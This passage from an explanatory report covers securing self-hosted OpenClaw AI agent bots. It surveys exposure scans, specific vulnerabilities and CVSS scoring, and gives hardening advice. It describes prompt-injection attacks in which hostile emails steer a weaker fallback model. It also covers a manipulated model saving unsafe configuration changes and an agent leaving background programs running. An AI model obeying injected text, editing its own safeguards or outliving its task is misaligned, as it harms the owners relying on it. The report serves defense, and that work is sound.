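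The dispute has since spread to Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation on December 9, according to AP's *Meta faces a UK investigation into restrictions for third-party AI agents* (2026). The regulator says Meta cut off several competing agents in November, when it launched its own agent, Muse, in the UK. The regulator may order Meta to let them back in while it investigates. Meta says there is no reason to intervene.

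It isn't clear how these rules apply to a self-hosted bot. A shop whose OpenClaw agent answers questions about orders seems to fall under the customer-service exception. Someone running an assistant for their own use isn't selling AI to anyone, so the ban on AI providers may not cover them, but AI is the assistant's main function. The EU order concerns the business interface and may not protect a linked personal account. Owners outside the EU have even less assurance that a WhatsApp bot working today will still work next year.

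### When the model provider refuses

Model providers commonly limit how many requests and tokens an account can use per minute. An agent often reaches the token limit first because it resends its conversation history with every call. If the limit is 500,000 input tokens a minute, an agent can make 25 calls of 20,000 tokens each. If a padded search result or an endless task brings a conversation to 265,000 tokens, the agent can make only one such call a minute. Other conversations on the same account then slow down or fail, even if the owner has set a high spending cap.

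Retries can make this worse, as they do with messages. If the software library tries each call four times and the gateway runs the library four times, one failed step produces 16 requests. The owner should let only the library or the gateway retry, with a longer pause before each new attempt.

A provider can also suspend an account that breaks its rules. It attributes requests to the account's owner, even when a stranger wrote the text. Someone with access to a public bot could therefore send prohibited requests until the provider acts against the owner. The owner of a personal bot can prevent this by having it ignore strangers' messages, and a business can block abusive senders before their text reaches the model.

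A provider can also disrupt an agent that runs on a flat monthly subscription. It may intend the subscription for its own apps and charge per token for use through other programs. If it starts to enforce this rule, the agent suddenly stops working or becomes much more expensive. Providers have a reason to restrict such agents, because flat subscriptions suit people who type a few questions a day, whereas an agent with scheduled jobs can use tokens around the clock.

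### Switching to a second model

An owner can name a fallback model for the gateway to use when the first one fails. A smaller model from the same provider may have its own quota, but it won't help if the provider suspends the account. A model from another provider would still work, but that company would then receive the conversation too. A model on the owner's hardware needs no outside service but is usually weaker.

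A weaker model may also be easier to manipulate. At the lowest and highest success rates in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 0.5% and 8.5%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would be

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10% for the most resistant model, and

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83% for the least resistant.

The program around the model doesn't necessarily make up for this. In tests by Li, Hu and colleagues, ZeroClaw stopped most planting attacks when running GPT-5.4 but let most through when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the choice of attacks exaggerates the difference.

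An attacker could force the switch by using up the first model's quota and then sending the hostile message. The attacker may not need to time the message, because a hostile email that the strong model reads and ignores stays in the conversation. If the quota then runs out halfway through the task, the gateway passes that conversation to the weaker model, which might follow the email's instructions.

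The owner can reduce this risk by giving the fallback fewer tools. It could answer questions and record requests, but leave emails, payments and commands until the main model is back. It should also start without the earlier conversation history where possible. Some bots may not need a fallback model and could instead send a fixed reply saying the agent is temporarily unavailable, which uses no tokens and can't be changed by anyone's instructions.

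## How many self-hosted bots are exposed, and how serious are the known flaws?

To estimate how many agents are exposed, scanning companies send a short request to millions of internet addresses and look for signs of OpenClaw in the replies. The usual sign is the control page, a web page where the owner chats with the agent and changes its settings. By default, the gateway serves this page on port 18789 (a port is a numbered connection point on a machine). In 2026 the totals ranged from about 21,000 to more than 250,000, and much of the difference seems to come from the counting methods.

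### What each scan counted

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted web pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". The search didn't include the name OpenClaw, which was only two days old, so it would have missed any gateway already using it. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives a total for nearly two weeks instead of a single day.

SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other companies' security, looked for more signs, including the small icon that browsers show in a tab, names in security certificates, and domain records, according to *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a point-by-point check of the company's findings. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) also used Censys data, but searched for OpenClaw's technical fingerprint on four ports. *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* (AI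 Insight Log) describes a public "watchboard" that lists instances with their addresses partly hidden.

| Date in 2026 | Instances | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys |
| January 27 to February 8 | over 30,000 | Cruz |
| February 9 | 40,214 | *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* |
| March 31 | 63,070 | CyberDesserts |
| not given | 250,586 | AI Insight Log |

SecurityScorecard's total soon rose to more than 135,000, which Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, describes as a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes the growth to new users, but it is very unlikely that people installed nearly 100,000 gateways within hours. A scan also finds more machines as it covers more of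 the internet, and the total grows faster if offline machines stay on the list.

The February total also counted some machines more than once. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports 28,663 network addresses for the 40,214 instances, or about 1.4 per address. A gateway with several domain names might appear several times.

The figures don't establish whether exposure was rising or falling. CyberDesserts concludes that it fell by 53% between February and the end of March, but this compares counts from two different companies. Censys's March total was nearly three times its own January figure, but those counts aren't comparable either, because Censys searched for different things each time.

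In May, reports on sandbox escapes cited about 245,000 instances. This is close to the watchboard's total, so both figures may come from the same list. Neither shows that that many gateways were online at once.

All these counts also miss gateways behind a tunnel such as Cloudflare's, and Censys knew of no reliable figure for how many owners used one. Strangers can still send oversized or slow requests to a bot that receives its webhooks through a tunnel, so the counts are a poor measure of how many owners the webhook flaws put at risk.

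### Visible gateways and open ones

A scanner can usually load the control page but not use it. Censys found that most of the instances it could reach required a token, a long password that the gateway generates.

The security company Modat found an even larger gap between the number of machines that advertise OpenClaw and the number that strangers can reach. It looked for hosts that advertised the program through mDNS, a protocol that devices use to find each other on a local network. Of the 1,487 it found, only 88, or 6%, had a control page open to the internet on January 28.

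Estimates of the share of instances that are vulnerable also vary. Infosecurity Magazine reports 63%, while SecurityScorecard gives 35.4% in its own post. SecurityScorecard updated its dashboard every 15 minutes, so the figures may differ partly because they come from different dates. Scanners presumably infer most of these weaknesses from the version number, because testing them would mean breaking into strangers' machines. An outdated gateway can count as vulnerable even if an attacker would first have to get its owner to click a link.

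flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026) makes a more alarming claim, that 63% of reachable instances have no login at all. This contradicts Censys. It's also exactly the percentage that Infosecurity Magazine gives for vulnerable instances, so the blog may have confused the two.

The open ones were easy to take over, though. MITRE describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed control interfaces in January. The researcher read the passwords for connected apps from OpenClaw's configuration file, then used the chat window to get the agent to use its skills and gained root access (full administrator rights) inside the agent's container. Someone with that much control can shut the bot down directly instead of flooding it with requests.

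*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) points out that the configuration may also hold keys for several model providers. A thief could use these keys from another machine and run up the owner's bill without sending the bot another message. Spending limits in the gateway wouldn't stop this, so the owner would need a limit at the provider.

### Whether the gateway listened to everyone by default

According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard blamed the exposure on OpenClaw's default settings, which made the gateway listen on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network connection the machine has. A safer default would be 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach.

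The *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* checked this claim against the code of version 2026.2.6-3. The claim was wrong for gateways installed directly on a computer, which listened only on loopback (accepting connections only from that same computer) unless the owner chose otherwise. It was right for installations using Docker Compose, a tool that runs programs in containers. That configuration made the gateway listen on every network connection, because otherwise nothing outside the container could reach it.

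Even then, the gateway would not start without a token or password if it listened beyond loopback. The developers had tightened this check on January 26. Before that, it seems to have blocked only gateways whose owners had turned login off, so a gateway with a login method but no password set might still have started. This could have affected many people, since 78% of the instances in SecurityScorecard's count still showed one of the program's old names on the control page. An early table of settings, reproduced in the Chinese blog post *openclaw gateway的网络绑定模式*, already lists a login as required outside loopback, but the code may not have fully enforced this.

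The default for containers has since varied between versions. In one version of OpenClaw's documentation, the gateway listens only on loopback even inside a container, so nothing outside can connect until the owner changes the setting. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, the gateway now detects that it is in a container and listens on every network interface, but it still requires a login. The container image doesn't open a port on the host machine by itself.

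A home computer that listens on every connection usually isn't visible from the internet, because the router blocks incoming traffic. A rented server typically has a public address and no such router, which probably explains why cloud companies hosted so many of the instances. Alibaba Cloud alone hosted 45% of those in SecurityScorecard's February count. Docker can also expose a port that the owner may believe is closed, because traffic to a container's published port can bypass the ordinary rules of UFW, a common Linux firewall.

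### Takeovers through the owner's own browser

In early 2026, even owners who kept the gateway on loopback could lose control of it by visiting a malicious website. The browser runs on the same machine as the gateway, so a malicious page could use the browser to reach the loopback address, which outsiders can't reach directly.

University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-25253. The control page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it and connected to that address immediately. An attacker could therefore make a link that named the attacker's server as the gateway. When the owner followed the link, the control page sent the stored token to that server.

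With the token, the attacker's web page could connect to the real gateway through the owner's browser, turn off the safety controls and run commands. A long, random token gave no protection, because the attacker didn't have to guess it. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw a few days before researchers at DepthFirst made it public on February 3.

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* describes an attack known as ClawJacked. According to TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'*, a website that the owner visited connected to the local gateway and guessed passwords until one worked, which gave it full control. The attack didn't involve stealing a token, and the owner didn't have to click anything or install a plugin.

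How well this worked depended on the password. Suppose the page could try 100 passwords a second. It would get through a list of 10,000 common passwords in

10,000 ÷ 100 = 100 seconds.

OpenClaw's documentation recommends a random token of 64 hexadecimal characters, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to guess. Setup generates a token by default, so the attack mainly threatened owners who had chosen their own password.

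OpenClaw's developers rated ClawJacked high severity and released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, the gateway still never locks out a local program after wrong passwords, because that could lock out the owner. It slows these attempts instead, and separately limits guesses from web pages.

The *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* dismissed a complaint about local access without a login, on the grounds that OpenClaw deliberately trusts the owner's machine. ClawJacked shows the weakness in that reasoning, because the browser runs code from every website the owner visits, even if the owner trusts every program on the computer.

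### 470 advisories and 1,309 reports

Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories about OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. They arrived in three waves:

| Period | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 73 | 4.3 |
| February 17 to 28 | 150 | 12.5 |
| March 1 to April 15 | 247 | 5.4 |

The gateway accounted for 121 of the flaws, including 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. The channel adapters had 119, and the checks on which commands an agent may run had 77. Many of these flaws arose because OpenClaw tried to recognize a forbidden command from its text, but people can write the same command in many ways, for example by splitting it over two lines or shortening an option.

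Only 11 advisories concerned the text that the model reads. The project's security policy excludes prompt injection, so the low count doesn't mean that prompt injection is rare.

Flaws can also be more dangerous in combination than their individual ratings suggest. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three flaws, each rated moderate or high in its own advisory, that together let an attacker go from a model's tool call to running code on the host machine without logging in. An owner who postpones the moderate fixes might leave such a path open.

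In a post on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger says the project received 1,309 reports from January 10 to April 30. The developers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, so the other 28 were presumably still open. Researchers had counted 470 advisories two weeks earlier, which is consistent with the 535 published.

Steinberger argues that the most alarming reports were the least reliable. Of 109 rated critical, the developers closed 95 as invalid, or 87%. Among the remaining 1,200 reports, the figure was

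(746 − 95) ÷ 1,200 ≈ 54%.

He considers some reports worthless, such as those that say only that an agent can run commands, or that someone who already has the token can do harm. He also connects these reports to a wider problem. In January, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reported flaws because so many reports sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could exploit.

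The numbers support his complaint, but the project itself decides which reports are valid. It closes even an accurate report as invalid if the behavior described fits its trust model. Some of the 746 were probably nonsense, and others may have been accurate warnings about risks the developers had decided to accept, but the post doesn't separate the two.

The number of published advisories isn't an exact count of flaws either. Corgea's list includes several entries marked as duplicates, and an incomplete fix leads to another advisory for the part it missed. The total also depends on how many people are looking for flaws. Fort says his company, AISLE, accounted for about a fifth of the advisories when he wrote.

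Researchers and developers also disagree about real flaws. In the online discussion *OpenClaw privilege-escalation bug*, Steinberger disputes that any stranger could take over a gateway by sending a Telegram message. The flaw was in a chat command for approving new devices. An earlier fix made the approval function check the caller's permissions, but the chat command didn't pass them on, and the function approved the request without them. To exploit this, an attacker already needed access to the gateway and permission to send commands.

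That makes the flaw fairly minor for an owner who doesn't share the bot. In a team, it could have let a colleague with limited rights approve a device with much broader rights.

### The Trail of Bits review

According to ClawBeat's AI-written summary of the project's announcement, the Trail of Bits audit confirmed 24 flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The developers fixed everything that needed action in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a release for owners who want security fixes with few other changes. The reviewers used OpenAI's Codex to search for flaws, and people then checked the results.

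The review was part of Patch the Planet, a program that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. Trail of Bits offers each selected project a week of one engineer's time, and it both reports flaws and writes fixes. The program had reported 2,055 issues across 72 projects, an average of about 29 per project. OpenClaw's 24 is therefore not unusual, although the projects vary greatly in size and not every reported issue is a confirmed flaw.

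The review reported no critical findings, which is good news for owners who keep their gateway up to date. But if OpenClaw got the standard week, one engineer can't have examined all of such a large program closely. OpenAI also supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger, so the review isn't fully independent, although Trail of Bits has a reputation to protect.

The two findings rated high may be the September flaws involving Slack group conversations and excluded rooms, because version 2026.8.1 fixed both and both score in the "high" range.

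### Why similar flaws score 8.7 or 6.9

Similar webhook flaws got different CVSS scores partly because scorers disagreed about whether the loss of availability was high or low, as with BlueBubbles and Google Chat. The scores also depend on which version of CVSS was used.

The older version, 3.1, uses a formula. For a flaw that affects only availability, and that anyone can exploit over the internet without a login, special conditions or the owner's help, it simplifies to

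score = 3.887 + 6.42 × A,

rounded up to one decimal place. A is 0.56 if the loss of availability is high and 0.22 if it is low. This gives

3.887 + 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 7.48, so 7.5, and

3.887 + 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 5.30, so 5.3.

Version 4.0 of the scale replaced the formula with a table based on experts' judgments. The same flaw gets 8.7 or 6.9 under that version. Corgea and Positive Technologies agree about the danger of the idle audio connections in OpenClaw's phone plugin, but Corgea lists 7.5 and Positive Technologies gives 8.7, apparently because they use different versions of the scale.

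The rating is high if an attacker can shut users out completely, and low if the service only slows down or fails occasionally. The flaws that OpenClaw fixed in February deserve the high rating because they could crash the whole gateway. A score of 6.9 seems more accurate for handlers that already had limits, because a stranger could delay messages or block one webhook but probably couldn't crash the gateway without sending a lot of traffic.

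VulnCheck scored the severity of similar flaws inconsistently. It gave 6.9 to the Feishu handler that parsed requests before checking the signature, and 8.7 to the Microsoft Teams handler that parsed them before checking the token.

None of these scores reflects what an outage costs. Suppose a hobbyist's bot is down for three hours. The owner gets a late reminder or restarts the gateway. Now suppose a clinic takes 15 bookings an hour through its bot, each worth $20 in profit, and half of the people who get no answer go elsewhere. The same outage costs

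15 × 3 × 0.5 × $20 = $450.

CVSS lets owners adjust a score for how much they need the bot to be available, though few probably do. In version 3.1, a hobbyist who hardly needs it can multiply the availability impact (A) by 0.5, and a clinic that depends on it can multiply A by 1.5. The flaw that scores 7.5 in a database then scores 5.7 for the hobbyist and 9.3 for the clinic.

### Why internet exposure is out of scope

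OpenClaw's security policy lists "Public Internet Exposure" among the issues that don't count as vulnerabilities. Taken literally, this would exclude every webhook flaw, because a webhook has to be reachable from the internet. But the developers fixed these flaws and published advisories about them.

The policy makes more sense when read with the next item on the list, which covers using OpenClaw in ways the documentation advises against. The documentation warns owners never to expose the gateway without a login, so if an owner does and a stranger takes over, the program has worked as designed. But OpenClaw's own instructions tell owners to make webhooks reachable, so the owner is not at fault if strangers can exhaust the server through one.

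ClawJacked was an even clearer case, because the owner hadn't exposed anything. It would still help if the policy stated the distinction explicitly, because a researcher who reads only the short list might decide not to report a real webhook flaw.

The rule also saves the developers from answering a separate report for each of the thousands of gateways that scanners find. But a default setting can also cause exposure, as it did with Docker Compose, and owners who never read the documentation depend on the defaults.

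### Signs of real attacks

Attackers look for machines that might run OpenClaw. CyberDesserts cites the monitoring company GreyNoise, which saw 9,993 addresses probing port 18789 on March 31 and classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs also use this port, so not all of the probes were aimed at OpenClaw, and a probe doesn't mean that anyone broke in.

Intruder (2026), which sells security scanning, says it observed attacks on Moltbot, as OpenClaw was then called, including credential theft. It also warns of malicious plugins that steal passwords or add machines to botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Intruder's account is the most direct claim of actual harm, but it comes from a press release, and the company benefits from the alarm.

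SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the exposed instances, or 1.4%, to earlier breaches. This doesn't show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. A breach may have happened through another program on the server, or before the current owner rented it, since cloud companies reassign addresses from one customer to another. Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless treats the figure as evidence that attacks had already begun.

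The University of Toronto's notice on CVE-2026-25253 reports no confirmed widespread exploitation. But an attack through the owner's browser would be hard to see from outside, because the traffic to the gateway never leaves the machine. The owner might notice only that the agent had changed its settings or run an unfamiliar command.

Honeypots, decoy servers that record what intruders do, can provide better evidence than address counts. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a decoy gateway, so researchers could use its records to tell whether visitors were only checking which program was running or trying to steal keys. A decoy that only waits for connections would miss attacks like ClawJacked, which begin when an owner opens a web page.

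Most reported attacks involve theft or takeover, not outages. An attacker who controls a gateway can sell the stolen keys or mine cryptocurrency on the computer, and usually earns more if the bot keeps running and the owner suspects nothing.

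## How should a self-hosted bot be hardened?

Suppose someone rents a small Linux server with 4 GB of memory and runs OpenClaw on it. The owner messages the agent through a Telegram bot and a WhatsApp account linked to a spare phone number. The agent answers questions, keeps a calendar and summarizes the owner's inbox every morning. The owner's sister sometimes uses it too, and it is in a family group on Telegram.

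Renting a server is a security measure because someone who takes over the agent gets the calendar, mailbox and chats it can reach, but not the photos and tax records on the owner's laptop. However, the owner has to pay rent, and the server has a public address with no home router in front of it.

### Closing the ports

On an ordinary installation, the gateway listens only on loopback, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, so the owner can't open the control page directly from a laptop. SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote server, can create an encrypted tunnel from a port on the laptop to the gateway's port. A private network such as Tailscale, which links a person's own devices, also works and is easier to use from a phone.

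With either method, scanners can't find the control page and strangers can't guess its password. SSH usually stays open to the internet, so the owner should log in with a key instead of a password. The tunnel also brings back some of the risk from ClawJacked. While it is open, the gateway is reachable at the laptop's loopback address, so a malicious web page in the laptop's browser can try to connect. It's best to close the tunnel after use.

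The bot can collect its Telegram messages by polling, and the linked WhatsApp account opens its own connection, so the server needs no other open port. Outsiders then can't reach the webhook flaws found in the spring or any still undiscovered. Polling doesn't help against a flood of chat messages or a hostile email, because those arrive through the platform or the inbox.

The owner should check the result with a port scan from another computer. If OpenClaw runs in Docker, the usual firewall rules may not cover its ports. The July 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Security* gives rules for DOCKER-USER, a list of rules applied before Docker's own. IPv6, the newer internet address system, needs a separate set, without which a port closed on IPv4 can stay open on IPv6.

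### When the bot needs a webhook

Phone calls and LINE require a webhook, and some owners choose one for Telegram. According to OpenClaw, its Telegram webhook has its own listener on loopback port 8787, separate from the control page on port 18789. The owner can therefore put a reverse proxy in front of the webhook. A reverse proxy is a web server, such as nginx, that receives requests from the internet, passes on only those for a chosen path, and returns an error for the rest. A proxy that forwards the gateway's main port would also expose the control page to the internet.

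By default, nginx refuses bodies over 1 MB and collects the whole body before passing it on. Slow uploads then tie up the proxy's connections, which are cheap, instead of the gateway's. But its time limit for bodies covers only the pause between two pieces of data. Someone who sends one byte a second never exceeds it, and a body of 1 MB would take

1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

So the owner also needs a limit on simultaneous connections.

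Proxies usually apply such limits to each network address, which works poorly for messaging platforms. Suppose the proxy allows each address 60 requests a minute, and a busy group produces 90 messages a minute, all arriving from one Telegram address. The proxy rejects 30 of them, perhaps including the owner's, and Telegram sends these again later, on top of the new ones. An attacker's messages in the group arrive from the same address as everyone else's, so the limit can't single them out. Someone who forges requests from 100 rented machines, each with its own address, can send 6,000 a minute without exceeding the limit.

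If a platform sends from fixed addresses, the proxy can admit only those and give them a generous limit. Otherwise it needs a tight limit for unknown addresses and a separate check on total load. Limits on individual people can only apply after the gateway has verified the message and knows the sender's account.

### The gateway's own limits

The table gives the current defaults from OpenClaw's *Rate limiting*.

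| What the gateway limits | Default | Counted per | Local connections exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open WebSocket connections before login | 128 at once | address | no |
| Wrong passwords or tokens | 10 in 60 seconds, then a 5-minute lockout | address and type of credential | yes |
| The same from a web page | same | address, or website if the connection is local | no |
| Wrong credentials at the general webhook address | 20 in 60 seconds, then a 60-second lockout | address | no |
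| Administrative changes | 30 in 60 seconds for each type | device and address | no |
| New sessions from code editors | 120 in 10 seconds | connecting program | no |
| Restarts on request | 30 seconds apart | gateway process | no |

These measures protect the gateway's own connections but don't restrict how many messages an approved person can send through Telegram. The queue, the spending cap and the limits on loops, storage and calls have to contain the work that messages cause.

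The first limit addresses an earlier flaw, described in the GitHub Advisory Database, that let strangers open any number of connections before logging in. OpenClaw set it to 128 so that 100 people at one venue could connect at once. The owner in the example, who has a phone and a laptop, could set it much lower, though this hardly matters while the port is closed.

The lockout slows password guessing but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who makes nine wrong guesses a minute never triggers it and gets through a list of 10,000 common passwords in

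10,000 ÷ 9 ≈ 1,111 minutes,

or about 18.5 hours. With 100 addresses it takes about 11 minutes. The gateway also keeps its counts in memory, so a new process starts from zero. Someone who can crash the gateway could clear their own lockout.

Until version 2026.3.31, attackers could also avoid the limit on password guesses by using fake device tokens, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-41333* (2026). A device token is the credential the gateway gives to an approved phone or laptop. The gateway presumably counted these guesses under the wrong type of credential. The flaw's severity score is 6.3, or 3.7 on the older scale, and an April assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists no exploitation.

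OSV describes a simpler flaw, in which gateways before version 2026.2.22 treated two written forms of the same address as separate clients. One client could therefore make 40 guesses a minute at the webhook password instead of 20. Neither flaw matters much if the owner uses the long random token that setup generates.

### When every visitor looks local

The exemption for local connections keeps owners from locking themselves out, but it is risky behind a proxy. A proxy on the same server passes on every request from the loopback address. If the gateway checked only the connection's source address, every visitor would count as local and be exempt from lockout. A stranger who guessed the password would also have their device approved automatically, as local devices are.

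Proxies therefore add a header with the visitor's real address, which the gateway accepts only from proxies that the owner has listed as trusted. If a request arrives locally with this header from an unlisted proxy, current versions reject it before checking any password, according to OpenClaw. The control page then stops working until the owner corrects the setting, which is inconvenient but much safer than leaving the page open to everyone.

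Some webhooks still work behind a proxy that isn't on the gateway's trusted list, because they have their own signature or password. However, the gateway then ignores the visitor's claimed address and applies one rate limit to all callers together, so one caller can use up the limit and block the others. Adding the proxy to the list therefore also protects availability.

The proxy must overwrite any address header from outside, or rebuild it safely. One common nginx setting adds the visitor's real address to the end of whatever list of addresses the visitor sent. The gateway reads the list from the end, which limits the damage, but OpenClaw still warns against that setting.

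The gateway can't distinguish visitors who arrive through a plain TCP forwarder from programs on the server, because the forwarder copies raw data from one port to another and adds no headers. OpenClaw advises against using one for remote access. Connections through an SSH tunnel look the same to the gateway, but SSH has already checked the visitor's key.

### Who may write to the bot

The owner writes to the new bot, receives a pairing code and approves it on the server. According to OpenClaw, codes expire after an hour and each channel holds at most three open requests. Three strangers could use up those requests and keep the sister from getting a code. For a bot with two users, it's simpler to enter both people's numeric Telegram IDs and WhatsApp numbers by hand and switch from pairing to a fixed allowlist. Unknown senders then get no code, but the owner has to edit the list for every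 new person.

Matching by name, which caused the allowlist bypasses, is still an option for several platforms, including Discord, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Each of these settings has "dangerously" in its name, and owners should leave them off.

Groups need separate rules. The owner can list which groups the bot serves and have it respond only when someone mentions it, so that ordinary conversation doesn't trigger paid model calls. OpenClaw includes the mention rule in its example setup for Telegram. The rule doesn't limit who may mention the bot, so any member of the group could give it instructions unless the owner also lists the people allowed to use it there.

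Even then, his messages can reach the model, because by default OpenClaw passes on quoted text and earlier messages from a conversation, whoever wrote them. The owner can restrict this to text from approved senders, but then the agent will sometimes miss what a question refers to.

The sister's private messages should also have their own session. The default setting puts everyone's private messages into one session, so she could see answers based on what the owner wrote. Running setup on the server normally turns on separate sessions, but an owner who writes the configuration by hand has to add the setting. Separate sessions also keep one person's long task from blocking the other. The drawback is that the owner's Telegram and WhatsApp conversations become separate too, although OpenClaw can link the two accounts.

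According to OpenClaw, an agent that can send messages may by default write to other conversations and other platforms. A hostile email in the morning summary could thus cause the agent to send a message on WhatsApp. The owner can confine the agent to the current conversation. The spare phone number also helps, because it limits the attacker to the bot's few contacts instead of everyone in the owner's address book.

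### The baseline configuration

OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* offers two ready-made configurations. The "secure" one keeps the gateway on loopback with a token, requires pairing on WhatsApp, and has the bot respond in groups only when mentioned. It does not change the agent's tools. The "hardened" one has the same settings and also removes most of the tools.

| In the hardened baseline | What it prevents | What the example bot loses |
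|---|---|---|
| No command line or programs | Running an attacker's script | Converting files or fixing things on the server |
| No file tools | Reading stored keys or rewriting memory files | Notes and documents |
| No scheduling or settings tools | Hidden jobs and weaker settings | New scheduled jobs on request |
| No starting or messaging other sessions | Spreading work or hostile text to other agents | Delegating long tasks |
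| One session per sender and platform | Mixing the sister's conversation with the owner's | A single conversation across both apps |

The example covers only WhatsApp, so the owner has to add the same rules for Telegram. It also sets no limit on memory or spending and doesn't turn on the sandbox.

An agent with this configuration can't do much, and OpenClaw expects owners to restore tools one by one. The settings tool should be among the last they restore. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes how a manipulated model with this tool could save dangerous changes. OpenClaw kept a list of settings the model couldn't change, but the developers had added new settings without extending the list. The gateway now lets the model change only a short list of low-risk settings.

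OpenClaw suggests having a second agent, with few or no tools beyond reading, summarize the inbox and pass the summary to the main agent. An attacker's email then can't directly make the second agent run a command or send a file. The email can still influence the summary, as hostile emails influenced the agent's notes in Walsh's attack.

Owners can also give different senders different tools, for example by letting the sister search the web but not change the calendar. These rules depend on who started the turn, so if the owner asks about something the sister wrote in the group, her text enters a turn that has all the owner's tools.

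### What version 2.0 leaves off

OpenClaw 2.0 (release 2026.8.1, according to SiliconANGLE) improved several defaults. *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that setup now stops a network installation that would expose the gateway without a login. One-time approvals for an automatic job expire if the job's behavior changes, according to TechSpot.

The sandbox is still off by default, so an agent with command-line access works directly on the server. The new store for passwords and keys keeps them out of the chat and the model's context but doesn't encrypt them on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). Anyone who copies those files or an unencrypted backup can read the passwords and keys. An optional connection to the password manager 1Password can supply them instead.

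The private chat mode, Incognito, is also off by default. Pogorelec notes that it keeps the transcript off the disk, but the model provider still receives every message and tools can still write files.

Someone may still get the bot's keys, so each key should give access to as little as possible. The example bot needs access to one calendar, a model key with its own spending limit, and its own email account, to which the owner forwards selected mail. Setting this up takes perhaps half an hour. An attacker who fools the agent, as Varonis fooled Pinchy, will then find far less to steal, and the owner can cancel each key without changing their own passwords.

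### The sandbox and its limits

An owner who restores the command line should set up the sandbox first. OpenClaw can run the agent's tools in a Docker container while the gateway stays outside. By default, tools in the sandbox can't reach the agent's normal workspace, but the owner can grant read-only or read-write access. OpenClaw also blocks certain folders from being connected to the container, including those that hold system settings and those that usually hold SSH or cloud keys.

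A hostile script can then read little and can't easily change the server. Some tasks become awkward because files must first be put into the container. An "elevated" mode runs commands outside the sandbox, so the owner should keep it off or limit it to themselves.

Version 2026.4.22 fixed four sandbox-related flaws known together as Claw Chain. Before that, the sandbox could fail even if the owner had done everything right. A container also shares the operating system's kernel with the server, so a flaw in the kernel can let an attacker out. The sandbox should therefore be a second barrier on a machine with nothing else of value on it. Sandboxing can also threaten availability, as Eykholt and colleagues found that leftover sandbox containers could exhaust the server.

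The sandbox doesn't restrict plugins, which run inside the gateway process and have the same access as the gateway. Even in a perfect sandbox, an agent with a messaging tool can send the owner's calendar to a stranger.

Limiting a bot's outgoing connections helps keep it from leaking data. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw in a stricter environment, holds requests to any unlisted host for the owner to approve or reject. The default list includes Anthropic's model service, GitHub and Telegram, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). A script that sends data to an unknown server would fail, but one that posts it to GitHub might not. A link preview would also get around the list. In tests by Li, Hu and colleagues, NemoClaw did only moderately better than plain OpenClaw.

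### Keeping the server alive

When a Linux server runs out of memory, the system kills a process to free some. It may kill the gateway or something the owner needs to log in. Limiting only OpenClaw's memory avoids this. ClawDocs' *Security Hardening*, an unofficial guide, gives an example container with a 2 GB limit, which would leave half of the example server's memory free. The bot may still crash under attack, but the owner can log in and see why.

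The same container runs without administrator rights, can't change its own program files, and has temporary folders limited to 64, 32 and 16 MB. These limits don't apply to OpenClaw's data folder. An ordinary Docker volume has no maximum size, so transcripts and memory files can still fill the disk. A limit on the number of processes stops a script that keeps starting copies of itself, but it wouldn't have stopped the two small background programs that the agent Ash left running.

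Automatic restarts keep a single crash from becoming a long outage. On most Linux servers, a program called systemd restarts crashed services. By default it stops restarting a service that starts five times within ten seconds, so a gateway that crashes immediately can stay down until someone notices. If the owner sets a ten-second pause between restarts, systemd never reaches that limit and keeps restarting the service indefinitely. This is usually better, except when a queued message causes the crash and is delivered again after each restart. The owner should get an alert after, say, three restarts in an hour and then look for the message.

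Because the bot may be down, the alert has to come another way, such as an email or text message from an outside monitoring service. In the simplest setup, the server contacts the service at regular intervals, and the service sends the alert if a check-in is missed. This needs no open port. With a Telegram webhook, the service can also request OpenClaw's built-in health page, but this shows only that the listener is running.

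A better test has the agent itself complete a small task and report to the service, because this also exercises the model. At 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per check in a fresh session, hourly checks use 48,000 to 120,000 tokens a day. At $3 per million, that is

$0.14 to $0.36 a day, or about $4 to $11 a month,

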